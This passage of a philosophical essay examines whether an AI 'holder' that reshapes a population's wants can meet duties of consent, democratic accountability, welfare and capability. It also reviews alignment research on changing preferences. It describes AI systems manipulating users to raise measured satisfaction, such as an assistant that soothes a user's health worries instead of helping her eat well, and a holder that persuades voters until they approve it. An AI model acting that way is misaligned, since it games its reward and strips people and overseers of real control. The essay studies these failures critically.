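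It would be hard to show that this government does wrong merely by shaping wants. It also may not be able to avoid influencing them, because doing nothing would leave tobacco companies to shape them through advertising. Carlsmith similarly argues that people who refuse to shape the future leave it to chance and to whoever else is trying to shape it, and he doesn't think either has a better claim in principle.

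The AI holder could copy these arrangements by publishing its programme and promising to stop if a majority voted against it. But the programme might change the voters before they voted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people oppose the programme at the start, and that each year it wins over 3% of those who still do. After *n* years, 60 × 0.97ⁿ per cent of people oppose it. The holder would lose a vote held at the start or after five years, when 51.5% would still be opposed. It would win an equally honest vote after ten years, when opposition would have fallen to 44.2%.

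Smoking campaigns change voters too, so this can't be a reason to reject every programme that affects the people who judge it. But smokers also hear from doctors, tobacco companies, friends and rival parties, so a government can persuade them about cigarettes without forming all the standards they use to judge governments. To be accountable in more than name, the AI holder would have to answer to people who had the power to stop it and whose standards it had not produced, such as independent courts or citizens outside the programme. If the holder gave people that power, however, they would by definition no longer be a managed population, and much of Pettit's objection to the holder would disappear.

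Parents in an ordinary democracy have a great deal of power over small children, who can't hold them to account. But relatives, teachers and courts can step in, and the children eventually become independent. So the objection to unaccountable power need not condemn parents in general, though it does give them a reason to accept outside checks and to let their power end.

Such checks work less well for remote generations. Living people can hold one another accountable for what they do to their successors, but in Cheap Justice they all gain from using up the resources, so they are poor judges of one another. Nobody can give later people a vote in advance. Their ancestors can only leave them able to undo what was done, which requires the spare resources that Zwarthoed asks for and some record of what earlier people wanted. Even then, Habermas's complaint would partly remain, because later people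 could never have the same power over their ancestors.

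## Which duties can be met by changing the person they are owed to

If an AI holder has taught everyone not to want a vote, it can truthfully say that everyone who wants a vote has one, because no one wants one. The four positions first differ on whether such a holder has kept its duties, and the answer depends partly on how each duty is worded.

The statement "if she wants a vote, she has one" is false only when she wants a vote and doesn't have one. The holder can therefore make it true either by giving her a vote or by getting her to stop wanting one. The percentage of her wants that the holder satisfies can also be raised in either way. Suppose she has ten wants and the holder satisfies six of them, or 60%. If she loses the other four, the holder satisfies 100% of her wants without having given her anything new.

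It is often fine to meet a conditional duty like this. A nurse who has to give patients painkillers when they are in pain does even better if she can prevent the pain. But most people who want a vote are hoping to get one, not to be relieved of wanting it. (Some wants are more like pain. An addict may be glad to lose a craving.)

One way to repair the duty is to say that each want creates a debt. Once a woman wants a vote, the holder owes her one, and it can't meet that debt by changing her mind, any more than a borrower can repay a loan by making the lender forget it. This protects adults in the managed population, who had wants before the holder began shaping them, but not the children in Cheap Justice, whose parents shaped their values before they wanted anything. Even the adults aren't fully protected, because a lender can forgive a loan, and a woman who no longer cares about voting may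 happily release the holder from its debt.

Another repair is to ask what the holder would do if she did want a vote. If it would refuse her, it fails in its duty even if she never asks. This is close to Berlin's view that a locked door limits a person's freedom whether or not she wants to go out. But nobody could provide everything that people might want, so this repair needs a list of the things that matter. A list of capabilities is one attempt at this.

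### Satisfying wants

People who build AI systems to serve human preferences face this problem in practice, because they have to specify exactly what a system should maximise. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified to know this at the start.

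In another of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. The first time counts as −100 by his own standards. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later time counts as +100, and over three or more steps the total favours changing him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can have one of two sets of wants and can't go back after a change. If the changed person would be more satisfied on average, a system that adds up her satisfaction as she feels it will always change her, provided it plans far enough ahead, as a system planning over twenty years might.

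Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of specifying which of a person's wants an AI system should count when those wants change. If only her final wants count, the system is free to choose them for her, and if only her initial wants count, it may hold her to them. In their example of the second problem, Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, and his therapy chatbot would keep encouraging them even if he was about to question them. A stricter rule allows the system to act only if every set of wants the person could come to have would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing, and often no action meets that standard. They conclude that each of the eight either tends to allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

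They also point out that changing the story about Bob while keeping the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose the system coaxed him into exercise that he dreaded at first and later loved. A rule that considers only how strongly he wants things before and after can't distinguish this case from the one with the conspiracy theories. So a duty to satisfy someone's wants can be met by changing those wants, unless the duty also depends on something else, such as how they changed.

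*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes several limits on how AI systems may change people. One is that a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values should not be in lasting conflict. A holder would violate this limit if it removed a woman's wish for political influence but left her belief that citizens ought to want it, though not if it changed both. Another limit is that she should endorse the change when she looks back on it with her final preferences, which a successfully shaped woman would do. The paper also proposes limits on manipulation and on distorting beliefs, and in a case like hers, protection would have to come mostly from those.

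### Satisfaction as evidence

Economists often treat people's choices as evidence of what is good for them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) argues that choices stop being good evidence when an AI system helps create the wants it satisfies. A restaurant that hypnotised its customers would get excellent reviews, but the reviews wouldn't show whether the food was good.

A subjective welfarist can accept this, since it concerns only how we find out whether people are well off. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, makes the stronger claim that satisfying a want someone else has induced is worth less to a person than satisfying one she formed herself. Perrier adds a condition to the First Welfare Theorem, which states when a competitive market leaves no way to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. The added condition is that nobody can manipulate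 how others form their preferences unless prices compensate the people manipulated or institutions govern the manipulation. If a firm sells a cheap service and also manipulates its customers, they may all buy what they want at the going price, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the outcome is efficient. This doesn't refute the welfarist, because Perrier builds the value of autonomy into the definition of welfare.

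In a later paper, also in *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) distinguishes manipulation from the side effects on other people that economists usually study, because manipulation changes the preferences economists would use to measure the harm. A factory's neighbours can still say how much they mind its smoke, but people whom a firm has manipulated may judge the harm by standards the firm gave them. Yet Perrier's definitions leave room for a holder to make people content with what they are given. Under them, a change in someone's preferences is "benign" if, afterwards, nothing within her budget and rights appeals to her more than what the plan gives her. Perrier means only that prices will still lead to the planned outcome, not that the change is morally acceptable. But the paper also requires institutions to protect rights that no amount of goods could make up for, and which rights those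 are depends on the person's own preferences. If a holder taught people to regard a larger flat as fair exchange for a vote, the vote would no longer be one of those protected rights.

### Consent

A person who consents to something permits what would otherwise wrong her. Consent is supposed to put her in charge of what others may do to her. Suppose the AI holder spends twenty years persuading people, then asks them to sign away any claim to a share in government, and they gladly sign. The holder has in effect made the decision for them, because its persuasion led them to agree.

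The holder could have asked for consent before the programme began. Asking first would be better, but a woman who agreed to have her wants changed might be unable to withdraw later, because she would no longer want to. Someone else would need to check on her, or the programme would need to pause so that she could hear from its critics.

Giving people alternatives also helps. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because of the values its makers gave it. They think this coerces the user only if she can't easily get meat some other way, and they suggest ensuring that people can always choose between AI systems with different values. In the managed population, one holder controls all the systems, so even several assistants might give people no real choice.

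Steingrüber and Baum also describe coercive power as the power to restrict people's freedom to act as they desire. This raises the puzzle about freedom that Elster and Berlin tried to answer, because by this definition an assistant that first talked a woman out of wanting meat would not coerce her by refusing to buy it.

Future people can't consent to anything now, so their elders may justify a choice by saying that future people would consent to it. Parents often make a similar appeal when they tell a child that she will thank them later, but parents who can shape her values can also make sure that she thanks them.

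### Terms nobody could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. This standard is stricter than consent because it depends on people's reasons, not on whether they happen to agree. If a woman in the managed population has good reason to object to her lack of influence, the holder wrongs her even if she never objects.

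It is less clear whether she still has such a reason. Scanlon did not want the answer to depend on each person's particular tastes, so he looked at the reasons people generally have in a given position. A holder that changed one woman's wants would not change those general reasons. But they depend partly on what people usually care about, which a holder that shaped an entire population would change.

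Applying the test to the shaping itself is safer. People who had not yet been shaped would have strong reason to reject a principle that allows a powerful party to remove their wants to avoid satisfying them, since it would make every promise to them worth less. A subjective welfarist would reply that they have no such reason if they will be equally satisfied either way.

Agreement produced by the holder could also hide how uncertain everyone should be. Steingrüber and Baum argue that reasonable people's disagreement about values is a reason for uncertainty, so those who impose values on others can't simply claim to be right and need some other justification, such as giving people a say. A holder that taught everyone the same values would end the disagreement without anyone learning whether those values were correct.

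### Votes

The holder could promise to obey a majority and keep its promise by persuading people until most of them agreed with it. Voters would lose some of their control over the holder, and the vote would become weaker evidence of what is best.

Steingrüber and Baum discuss Condorcet's jury theorem, according to which the majority of a large group is very likely to be right if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. For example, if 101 independent voters each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all take their opinion from one source that is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Real voters are never fully independent, and some versions of the theorem allow for some dependence, but a population that gets all its news from one holder is an extreme case of dependence.

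Enríquez, Pei and Pentland make a related argument in *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and democratic deliberation (not the tax proposal with the same short title). They warn that an AI system could manufacture a consensus by persuading people who have not gone through the reasoning and civic learning that make agreement valuable and, according to the paper, help make it binding. They prefer AI systems that find where people already agree to ones that write the consensus for them.

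In good deliberation before a vote, people often change their views after hearing evidence and objections, and Enríquez, Pei and Pentland count this among its benefits. A better duty would therefore allow opinion to change. It could require the holder to obey votes that follow open argument, in which the holder's opponents can reach everyone, and to let people vote again later. Publishing the holder's methods would not be enough because, as they point out, a fully transparent system could still manipulate people.

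A duty to rule legitimately may be no harder to get around, depending on what legitimacy means. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines it sociologically, so that power is legitimate if the people subject to it widely believe it is rightful. The paper uses this definition to show that an AI system can produce good results and still lack legitimacy. But a holder could meet the definition by teaching people that it had a right to rule. The definition is useful for describing what people accept, but a duty based on it would also need a condition on how they came to accept it.

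### Best interests

Guardians often have a duty to do what is best for the person in their care, whatever she says she wants. For a subjective welfarist, doing what is best for her is much the same as giving her what she wants, so the holder can meet this duty too by changing her wants. If health or friendship is good for her regardless of her wants, changing them does less to meet the duty, because she will still need medicine after the holder has taught her not to ask for it.

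But some of her interests depend on her aims. Losing her hearing is usually worse for a musician than for a painter. If the holder talks a young woman out of music, deafness would harm her less, and the holder may then feel justified in spending less on protecting her hearing. But she loses the chance to care about music. A duty that covered this loss would have to include her interest in which aims she comes to have, not just in achieving the ones she ends up with.

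It can also be hard to tell what is in her interest. Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to promote people's actual well-being, which they take to include objective aspects of flourishing as well as satisfied preferences. But a system can only estimate well-being from what people do and say, and shaping changes both. Even a holder that wanted to help might mistake the contentment it had caused for proof that it was succeeding, so someone else would need to check on people's health, schooling and friendships.

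### Capabilities and the ability to revise

Nussbaum's minimum levels of capability do not fall when people want less. But many capabilities are partly skills, and people lose skills they don't use. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) makes a similar point about institutions. An AI system might classify everyone's benefits correctly but give them no meaningful way to challenge the rules. If people have too few chances to practise challenging the rules, the institution may keep producing safe results while losing the habits that keep it accountable.

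After twenty years in which nobody had run a meeting or contested a ruling, people in the managed population could have very little idea how to do either, even if they still had the legal right. The holder could prevent this by giving local councils and juries real decisions to make and expecting everyone to serve occasionally. That expectation would conflict with Nussbaum's wish to let people decide whether to use their capabilities, though many countries already require jury service.

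If a duty to leave people able to revise their aims means that anyone who wants to revise them can, the holder can meet it by making sure that nobody wants to. So although this duty is directly about shaping and may seem the safest of all, it needs a stronger condition. The obvious one is that a person would succeed if she tried, but this still isn't quite enough, because she may be unable to try. A man terrified of flying would reach Rome if he boarded the plane, but he can't bring himself to board. Someone whose teachers made her ashamed of ambition may be in a similar position.

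Ruan's fuller list of conditions requires that people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, and be able to refuse or leave, revise their goals, and take part in governing the systems that structure their choices. The holder could try to make people indifferent to all of this, but it would still have to give them real power and hope that they never used it, which is riskier than giving them none.

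### Duties that shaping defeats or weakens

The table summarises how an AI holder could keep to the usual wording of each duty.

| Duty | How shaping keeps the wording | What people lose | A wording that resists better | Effect of shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy their wants | They want only what the holder provides | What they would otherwise have wanted and got | Count earlier wants, and new ones only if they formed in acceptable ways | Defeats it |
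| Obtain their consent | They agree to whatever it proposes | Control over what others do to them | Ask before shaping, with real alternatives and outside checks | Defeats it |
| Use terms nobody could reasonably reject | They no longer care about what the terms deny them | Grounds for complaint | Apply the test to the shaping itself | Weakens it |
| Obey a vote | It persuades them before they vote | Control over the holder, and independent judgement | Hold repeated votes after open argument | Defeats it |
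| Serve their best interests | They take up aims that are easy to serve | The chance to care about other things | Count their interest in which aims they form | Weakens it, or defeats it if interests are just wants |
| Secure their capabilities | They never use some of them | Skills, and knowledge of what they could do | Require regular use, with independent checks | Weakens it |
| Leave them able to revise their aims | They never want to | Occasions and confidence to reconsider | Require contact with critics, and resources for other lives | Weakens it |

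If a duty depends only on people's attitudes, an AI holder can meet it just by shaping those attitudes. This is true of duties to give people what they want, get their consent or follow their votes, unless the duties include further conditions. For example, if a vote only counts what people choose, a holder who controls their choices also controls the result. Shaping only weakens a duty that also depends on other facts, such as people's health or the real options open to them, because the holder would have to change those facts too, and others might notice.

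Shaping can still make these other duties harder to enforce. Someone usually has to complain before anyone investigates, and people who don't mind losing a capability won't complain. A court that waited for a case might never hear one, so the holder would have less to fear from breaking the duty, even though it would be as strict as before.

### The reply that nothing is lost

A subjective welfarist can deny that any of this matters if people are satisfied. On this view, consent and votes are valuable because they usually help people get what they want. If people can be just as satisfied without them, their lack of real consent is no more a problem than a healthy man's lack of medicine.

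The welfarist can also point out that holding people to their old wants may be cruel. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he was. Anyone who wants to bind the AI holder to what people wanted twenty years ago has to explain why those wants should outweigh the feelings of people alive today.

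This is a serious reply, but it commits the welfarist to several further claims. Alice's horror at what her assistant would do to her matters only through any distress it causes her at the time. It wouldn't count against the programme if everyone in the managed population would have refused it at the start. And if the holder ought to maximise satisfaction over the long run, the result about changing people implies that the holder must sometimes change them against their wishes. Counting only rational preferences would avoid some of these conclusions, but not if the shaping went deep enough.

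Bykvist's test also implied that the holder could either give people a vote or remove their wish for one, whichever was easier, as long as both left them equally satisfied. The holder would say that they did, but its evidence would be the contentment of people it had spent twenty years making content. By Ruan's argument, even a welfarist should want better evidence.

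## How to tell acceptable from unacceptable shaping

Some of the reworded duties count a person's new wants only if she formed them in an acceptable way. These duties need a rule that allows some kinds of shaping and forbids others. No parent or teacher could follow a rule against all shaping, since even a father who leaves his daughter in front of the television influences what she will want.

### What people would have wanted anyway

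One idea is to measure shaping against a baseline of no intervention. For future generations, Lippert-Rasmussen suggested using the preferences they would have developed if the previous generation had not intervened. Zwarthoed replies that "no intervention" could mean two things. It could mean that upbringing has no effect on what children want, but she can't see how that is possible, because removing every deliberate influence on children would mean not bringing them up. Or it could mean carrying on as usual, which she finds arbitrary. Children in the past probably grew up with much more frugal habits than Western children do now, and children in other parts of the world still do. It is hard to see why a modern Western upbringing should count as no intervention.

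Her reply seems right, and it weakens arguments on both sides of Cheap Justice. The parents can't say that they only let their children's natural tastes develop, and their critics can't say that the parents interfered with tastes that would otherwise have been natural.

What counts as "usual" can also change over time. If an AI holder compares each year's schooling and news only with the previous year's, it can change people a great deal in twenty years without departing far from what was usual. Clark's citizens similarly got used to a smaller forest as it shrank one acre at a time.

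We can compare what an adult wants now with what she wanted twenty years ago, but this doesn't show how much the holder changed her, because people's wants change over that time even if nobody steers them. We also need to know what she would have come to want without the holder. For a single app, researchers could compare its users with similar people who don't use it. But everyone in the managed population depends on the holder's systems, so there is nobody to compare her with. Switching those systems off would leave people without schools or news, which isn't what anyone means by leaving them alone.

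Kanwal and Tran let the baseline depend on the situation. For an AI tutor, they suggest comparing its pupils with those of a human tutor, not with children who have no teacher. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention gives poor guidance when people's preferences are already becoming harmful, as with discrimination, addiction or violence. A boy whose whole village despises its neighbours will probably learn to despise them too if nobody intervenes. So choosing a baseline requires judging which influences are good, and an AI holder should not be the judge of its own influence.

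### People who would not otherwise exist

Bykvist's test compares several lives that the same person could lead, but many future people would have no life under a different policy to compare with their own. Who is born depends on exactly when their parents conceive them. If one generation uses up a resource, its successors will take different jobs, meet different partners and have children at different times. After a century or two, probably nobody alive would have existed under another policy. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in 1984. A woman in the depleted world can't complain that a better policy would have given her better wants, because under that policy other people would have existed instead of her.

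The problem also means that her ancestors can't defend their policy by claiming it spared her the frustration of wanting things she could never have, because without the policy she would not have existed.

This problem affects only part of Cheap Justice. Parents who taught their daughter to be content with little could have taught the same daughter something else, so she can ask whether a different upbringing would have been better for her. The problem arises for what people did before she was conceived, and for remote generations. Even in those cases, some duties remain. If everyone who comes to exist has a claim to clean water and an education, a woman without them has a complaint, whether or not she could have existed in a better world.

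Carlsmith uses a thought experiment to distinguish creating a person from altering one. A boulder is rolling towards a button that will create someone who cares only about making paperclips. You can divert it towards another button, which will create someone who loves joy and beauty and is glad to exist. Carlsmith doesn't think diverting the boulder makes you a tyrant. You haven't broken into the paperclip-lover's house at night and changed her brain, and the person you created had no earlier wishes to override. A naive utilitarian, he adds, can't distinguish diverting the boulder from changing her brain if both lead to similar amounts of happiness, and the same seems true of a subjective welfarist.

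This difference separates remote generations, who have no wants yet, from the adults in the managed population, who already have them. Newborns are in between, because they already exist but have few wants to override. An AI holder that wanted to avoid overriding anyone could therefore leave the adults' wants alone, shape only their children, and wait for the children to replace them.

But Carlsmith thinks there are limits on what values people may create. New people might be unhappy with their existence or their values. Their creators might fail to provide resources or rights they owe them, even if the new people are glad to exist. Others might object to their creation, and the creators might later regret the values they chose. Carlsmith also imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. The dictator has brainwashed nobody, and no copy would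 complain, yet Carlsmith thinks this could still be tyranny over the future. If so, the objection must concern the dictator's power or the loss of everyone who might have disagreed with him, since the copies themselves are content.

AI developers may also create minds that want exactly what their makers need. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses Sun Probe, an imaginary AI system whose makers give it a deep desire to fly into the sun and then send it there. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that if the mission is trivial enough, Sun Probe lacks self-respect, and its makers do wrong by creating it. The paper adds another possible objection, that people who make willing servants give them no opportunity to reflect on their values and change them.

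Sun Probe has never wanted anything except its mission, which it fully approves of. If its makers still wrong it, then shaping can be unacceptable even when it overrides no earlier wants and the one shaped fully approves. The argument from self-respect assumes that Sun Probe's life has a worth that Sun Probe fails to recognise, which a subjective welfarist would deny. The objection about reflection assumes less, and it applies equally to parents who raise a child to want only to look after them. This objection is close to Zwarthoed's requirement that a child grow up able to reject what she learned.

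The same paper describes Emma, an AI system whose makers can't create her already wholeheartedly approving of her servitude. Her case is more like that of the adults in the managed population, because her makers would have to produce that approval after she exists.

### Approval before and after

A shaper can ask adults for their approval in advance. This protects them from changes they would hate, but it also lets them reject improvements because of what they want now. A man who despises his neighbours may refuse any programme that would make him fond of them. Someone who has always found music dull may see no reason to learn to enjoy it. Nobody can ask newborns or distant future generations in advance, so if such approval were always necessary, all upbringing would be wrong.

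A test based on later approval suits children better, since as adults they can judge what they learned before they could choose. But as with Bruckner's test, the shaping may have produced the approval.

The answer also depends on when the person is asked. A girl whose parents make her practise the piano might resent it at fourteen, be grateful at thirty, and at fifty wish she had spent the time with her friends. A shaper who may choose when to ask can pick the year with the most favourable answer. For simplicity, Kanwal and Tran require endorsement at a single date, but they mention that one could require it over a longer period instead.

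Asking people afterwards whether they approve of how their values were shaped is a good way to detect bad shaping, but a poor way to confirm that shaping was good. A holder that has spent twenty years trying to make people content has had every chance to prevent complaints, so their approval would show little. If many people still object, something has probably gone wrong. This test works for both children and adults, as long as they can answer without fear. Remote generations can also disapprove, but only after the people who shaped their world have died.

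### What people want for their own wants

Many people already have views about how they would like to change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish two kinds. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have. Someone might notice racist instincts in herself and wish she did not have them. A preference-change preference is about how the change happens. She might welcome a friend's arguments or a year abroad, but not hypnosis. Franklin and colleagues think both matter, because even a change she wants could happen in a way she rejects.

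This improves on asking people to judge changes by their current tastes. The man who finds music dull may still wish he enjoyed it, in which case a friend who takes him to concerts is helping him. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, give the example of an author who dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. They therefore object to recommender systems that try to avoid changing users at all. One earlier proposal penalised a system for moving people's preferences away from what they would have become under random recommendations. Such a rule could penalise a change the user welcomed as much as one she hated.

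Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system that understood how a recommendation would change someone should ask her first, much as film ratings warn viewers before they watch. But they admit that the system might first change her meta-preferences and then change her other preferences with her permission. They don't know how easy this would be, but they think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, walking past a burger restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch, but not her wish to be healthy.

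Twenty years is long enough to change people's deeper wishes too, so someone would have to record those of the managed population before the programme began. A woman might have written that she wanted politics to make her less angry but never wanted to stop caring about it. An outside body could then object on her behalf when she began to lose interest. But she may sincerely change her mind for reasons of her own, as can people who leave similar instructions about their medical care. The record should therefore prompt an investigation into why she changed, without binding her for life.

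Even an honest shaper would find some of these wishes hard to interpret. Franklin and colleagues point out that philosophers often define a person's real interests as what she would want if she were calm, informed and free from pressure. But some people feel that their emotional moments reveal their true preferences, so insisting on calm means adopting one meta-preference and rejecting another. Zwarthoed's definition of rational preferences also requires a calm mood, and an AI holder could use it to discount the anger of people who had just discovered what it was doing. Franklin and colleagues also warn against letting a weak meta-preference automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a man may love football but vaguely wish he cared less about it.

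A newborn has no wishes about how to change. By ten, she may want to be braver or less jealous of her brother, and her parents can start to help her. The test therefore applies more as a child grows up. Remote generations can't tell anyone what they want to become, so their ancestors could only guess.

### Openness, reversibility and shared norms

Colburn objects to influence that works only if people don't know about it. Ashton and Franklin argue that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, and that a person can know she is being manipulated, and even how, without escaping it. For example, a gambler can read all about how casinos keep people playing and still be manipulated by them. So openness may be necessary for shaping to be acceptable, but it isn't enough to make it acceptable.

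Openness helps more when it gives people something they can correct. Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender system show each user what it has inferred about her. If it has inferred that she loves 1970s musicals, she can say that she only watched them with her father. An adult in the managed population could correct her assistant in the same way. Parents can't be open with a newborn, but they can tell her later what they did and why. The parents in Cheap Justice could explain that they used up a resource that might have been hers and then taught her to live simply. To be open with remote generations, people have to leave records that every generation in between is willing to keep.

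Reversibility also differs between the two groups. Carroll and colleagues' result about long-term planning assumed that a person couldn't go back once the system had changed her. If she can go back, she can try a new way of living and then give it up. An AI holder could pause its programme in one region for five years, let its critics teach there, and see whether people recovered their old interests. In Cheap Justice, tastes may be easier to reverse than the damage to the world. Later people could learn to love forests again faster than they could regrow one, and they could not bring back an extinct species.

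Plenty of good shaping is irreversible. A child who has learned to read can't look at a page of print and see only marks, and nobody thinks her teachers should have left her that option. A deception that lasts a week can also be wrong even if its victim recovers completely. Reversibility is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for shaping to be acceptable. But irreversible shaping calls for more caution the less sure the shaper is of being right and the more people the shaping affects.

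Lewis wanted shapers to be subject to the norms they taught. A related test is whether they would accept the same methods used on themselves. The directors of an AI holder would presumably object if a rival spent twenty years making them less interested in running their company. If so, they recognise a reason against doing the same to other adults. Parents can't apply the test so directly, because children need guidance that adults don't.

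The test works better for remote generations than one might expect, because we all know what it is like to inherit a world and a set of tastes from people we could not argue with. We can ask whether we would want our great-grandparents to have used up the fish in the sea and taught our families not to mind. Our answer isn't neutral, since we grew up with what earlier generations left us and seldom miss what they didn't. Hardly anyone today misses the dodo, for example.

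### Eight rules for a system that can change people

Carroll and colleagues state the problem mathematically. In the standard model of a decision process, an AI system observes the state of the world, *s*, and takes an action, *a*, which leads to a new state, *s′*. A reward function, *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), scores each step, and the system aims to maximize its total reward over time. Usually *R* stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues add a person's cognitive state, *θ*, which includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and whatever else affects how she judges events. Each *θ* has its own reward function, *R*_θ, and the system's actions can change *θ* as well as the world.

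The same step can then get different scores, depending on which *θ* is used to score it. If no plan is best by every reward function the person could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous, meaning someone has to decide whose judgement counts. Describing *θ* as just another part of the world doesn't help, because the designers would still have to choose how to score it.

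They also need a baseline, so they imagine a system that always does nothing and work out how likely each sequence of the person's cognitive states would be. A system influences the person if it changes those probabilities.

Their eight rules differ in which of a person's wants the system counts. The table applies each rule to Bob and the conspiracy theories over ten steps. As before, each showing scores −100 by his original wants and +100 by his wants after he has changed. Doing nothing scores 0.

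| What the system counts | What it does to Bob | Problem with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| His wants at each moment | Changes him, for −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | Later satisfaction can outweigh any objection he has now |
| His final wants | Changes him, for 10 × 100 = 1,000 | It ignores his earlier objections completely |
| His initial wants | Leaves him alone | If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one |
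| The wants he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | It can't help him become wiser than he would have been anyway |
| His wants at each moment, using only plans that leave their natural course unchanged | Leaves him alone | It often rules out doing anything useful |
| His wants at each moment, without looking ahead | Leaves him alone | It misses harm that appears later |
| One set of wants that the designers choose | Depends on their choice | They have to know which wants are best |
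| Every set of wants he could come to have, each of which must rate the plan at least as highly as doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Doing nothing may be the only plan that passes |

The same numbers can also describe the story in which Bob learns to love exercise. The five rules that kept the assistant from leading him into conspiracy theories also keep it from helping him here, while the two that allow the exercise also allow the conspiracy theories. Only using wants chosen by the designers can get both cases right, because the designers have already decided that exercise is good for him and conspiracy theories are not.

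Making a system plan less far ahead rules out forms of influence that take many steps and leaves less time for others to succeed. But it is not a general solution, because the system will also ignore any damage it does beyond the period it plans for. It may show people misleading headlines because they click on them today, even though they will trust it less tomorrow. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid such clickbait.

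Two assumptions limit what the model shows. The first is that the system knows exactly how its actions change a person's wants. Real systems would have to learn this, so the problem is harder in practice. Carroll and colleagues also note that people in the model can't directly express preferences about how their wants change, because a reward function scores what happens in the world, not the move from one *θ* to another. Franklin and colleagues consider these preferences essential. The model gives good reason to doubt rules that only add up or compare the satisfaction of a person's different selves, but it doesn't show that every possible rule must fail. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously hopeful, because people often manage to help friends whose wants are changing without a theory of how to do it.

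### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran also find the strictest of the eight rules too cautious. They let a system try to improve people's lives as best it can estimate, but only within limits on how it changes those people. One limit is on the amount of influence. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance, at time *t*, between a person's expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under the baseline. The sum of Δ(*t*) over the whole period must not exceed a budget, *B*, and no single Δ(*t*) may exceed a maximum, *δ*.

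Suppose the AI holder moves a woman one unit further from the baseline each year. The yearly gaps of 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to 91 after thirteen years and 105 after fourteen, so the holder would exceed a budget of 100 in the fourteenth year. A one-unit change that lasted a century would use up the same budget. The sum therefore penalises lasting changes, including good ones, such as a love of music that a child learns at six and keeps all her life.

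Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum, *δ*, to limit how fast people change, but as written it limits how far someone may be from the baseline at any moment, so it would allow a sudden change that was small enough. The distance is also measured between averages, so a system that was equally likely to push a person towards either of two opposite extremes might appear to have no influence on her. Better formulas could fix these problems. Choosing *B*, *δ* and the baseline is harder, because it depends on which changes are worth having, and Kanwal and Tran leave that choice open. They call their proposal a sketch and have not tested it.

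They also require that the system not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. An AI holder would violate this if it told people that no elected council had ever achieved anything, but might not if it showed them beautiful kitchens every evening and never mentioned councils, since it would have told them nothing false. When the system is unsure what someone wants, Kanwal and Tran want it to preserve that person's ability to shape their own future. This suits children especially well, because nobody yet knows what they will care about. They add that systems with more influence should meet stricter requirements, so a holder that shaped a whole population would face the strictest.

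*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, instead of being aligned with preferences. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those norms. People already judge one another's influence by role. A swimming teacher may coax a frightened boy until he enjoys the water, but a doctor may not talk a patient into preferring the treatment that saves the hospital money. Roles could also distinguish the two stories about Bob, even though their numbers are the same. A fitness coach may encourage him to exercise because that is a coach's job, but a news service has no comparable reason to turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

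Negotiating norms for influence seems more promising than another way of adding up satisfaction, because the norms can take account of why someone is influencing a person and what that person expects from them. But the norms are only as fair as the negotiation. A population that depends on an AI holder has little to bargain with, and after twenty years its idea of a good assistant may have come from the holder. Parents can discuss what they owe a child with relatives, teachers and other parents, and the child can join in when she is older, but remote generations never can. Living people would have to negotiate on their behalf while also deciding how much to leave them.

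## What states have achieved by trying to change people's values

Worries about shaping matter only if a powerful party can change what people value. States have long tried to do this, mostly through schools and the press, but it is hard to tell how well they have succeeded. A government that rewrites its textbooks usually changes much else too, and people's views may shift because of those other changes. Economists have found a few cases in which they could at least partly separate the effects of the shaping from the effects of other changes.

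### New textbooks in Chinese high schools

Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese provinces introduced new politics textbooks as part of a reform that the government openly intended to influence pupils' beliefs. In a 2001 document, the ministry called for "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, made use of the fact that provinces adopted the books in different years, and only for pupils who were just starting high school. Two pupils a year apart could therefore have studied different books.

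In 2013 the researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, 18.6% of those they invited. The students came from 29 provinces and had started high school between 2006 and 2009. The researchers compared the change from one year group to the next in provinces that switched books with the change between the same year groups elsewhere. As a made-up example, if trust in officials rose by 0.3 points where the books changed and by 0.1 where they didn't, the estimated effect of the new books would be 0.2 points. This method removes the effects of lasting differences between provinces and of anything that affected a whole year group across the country.

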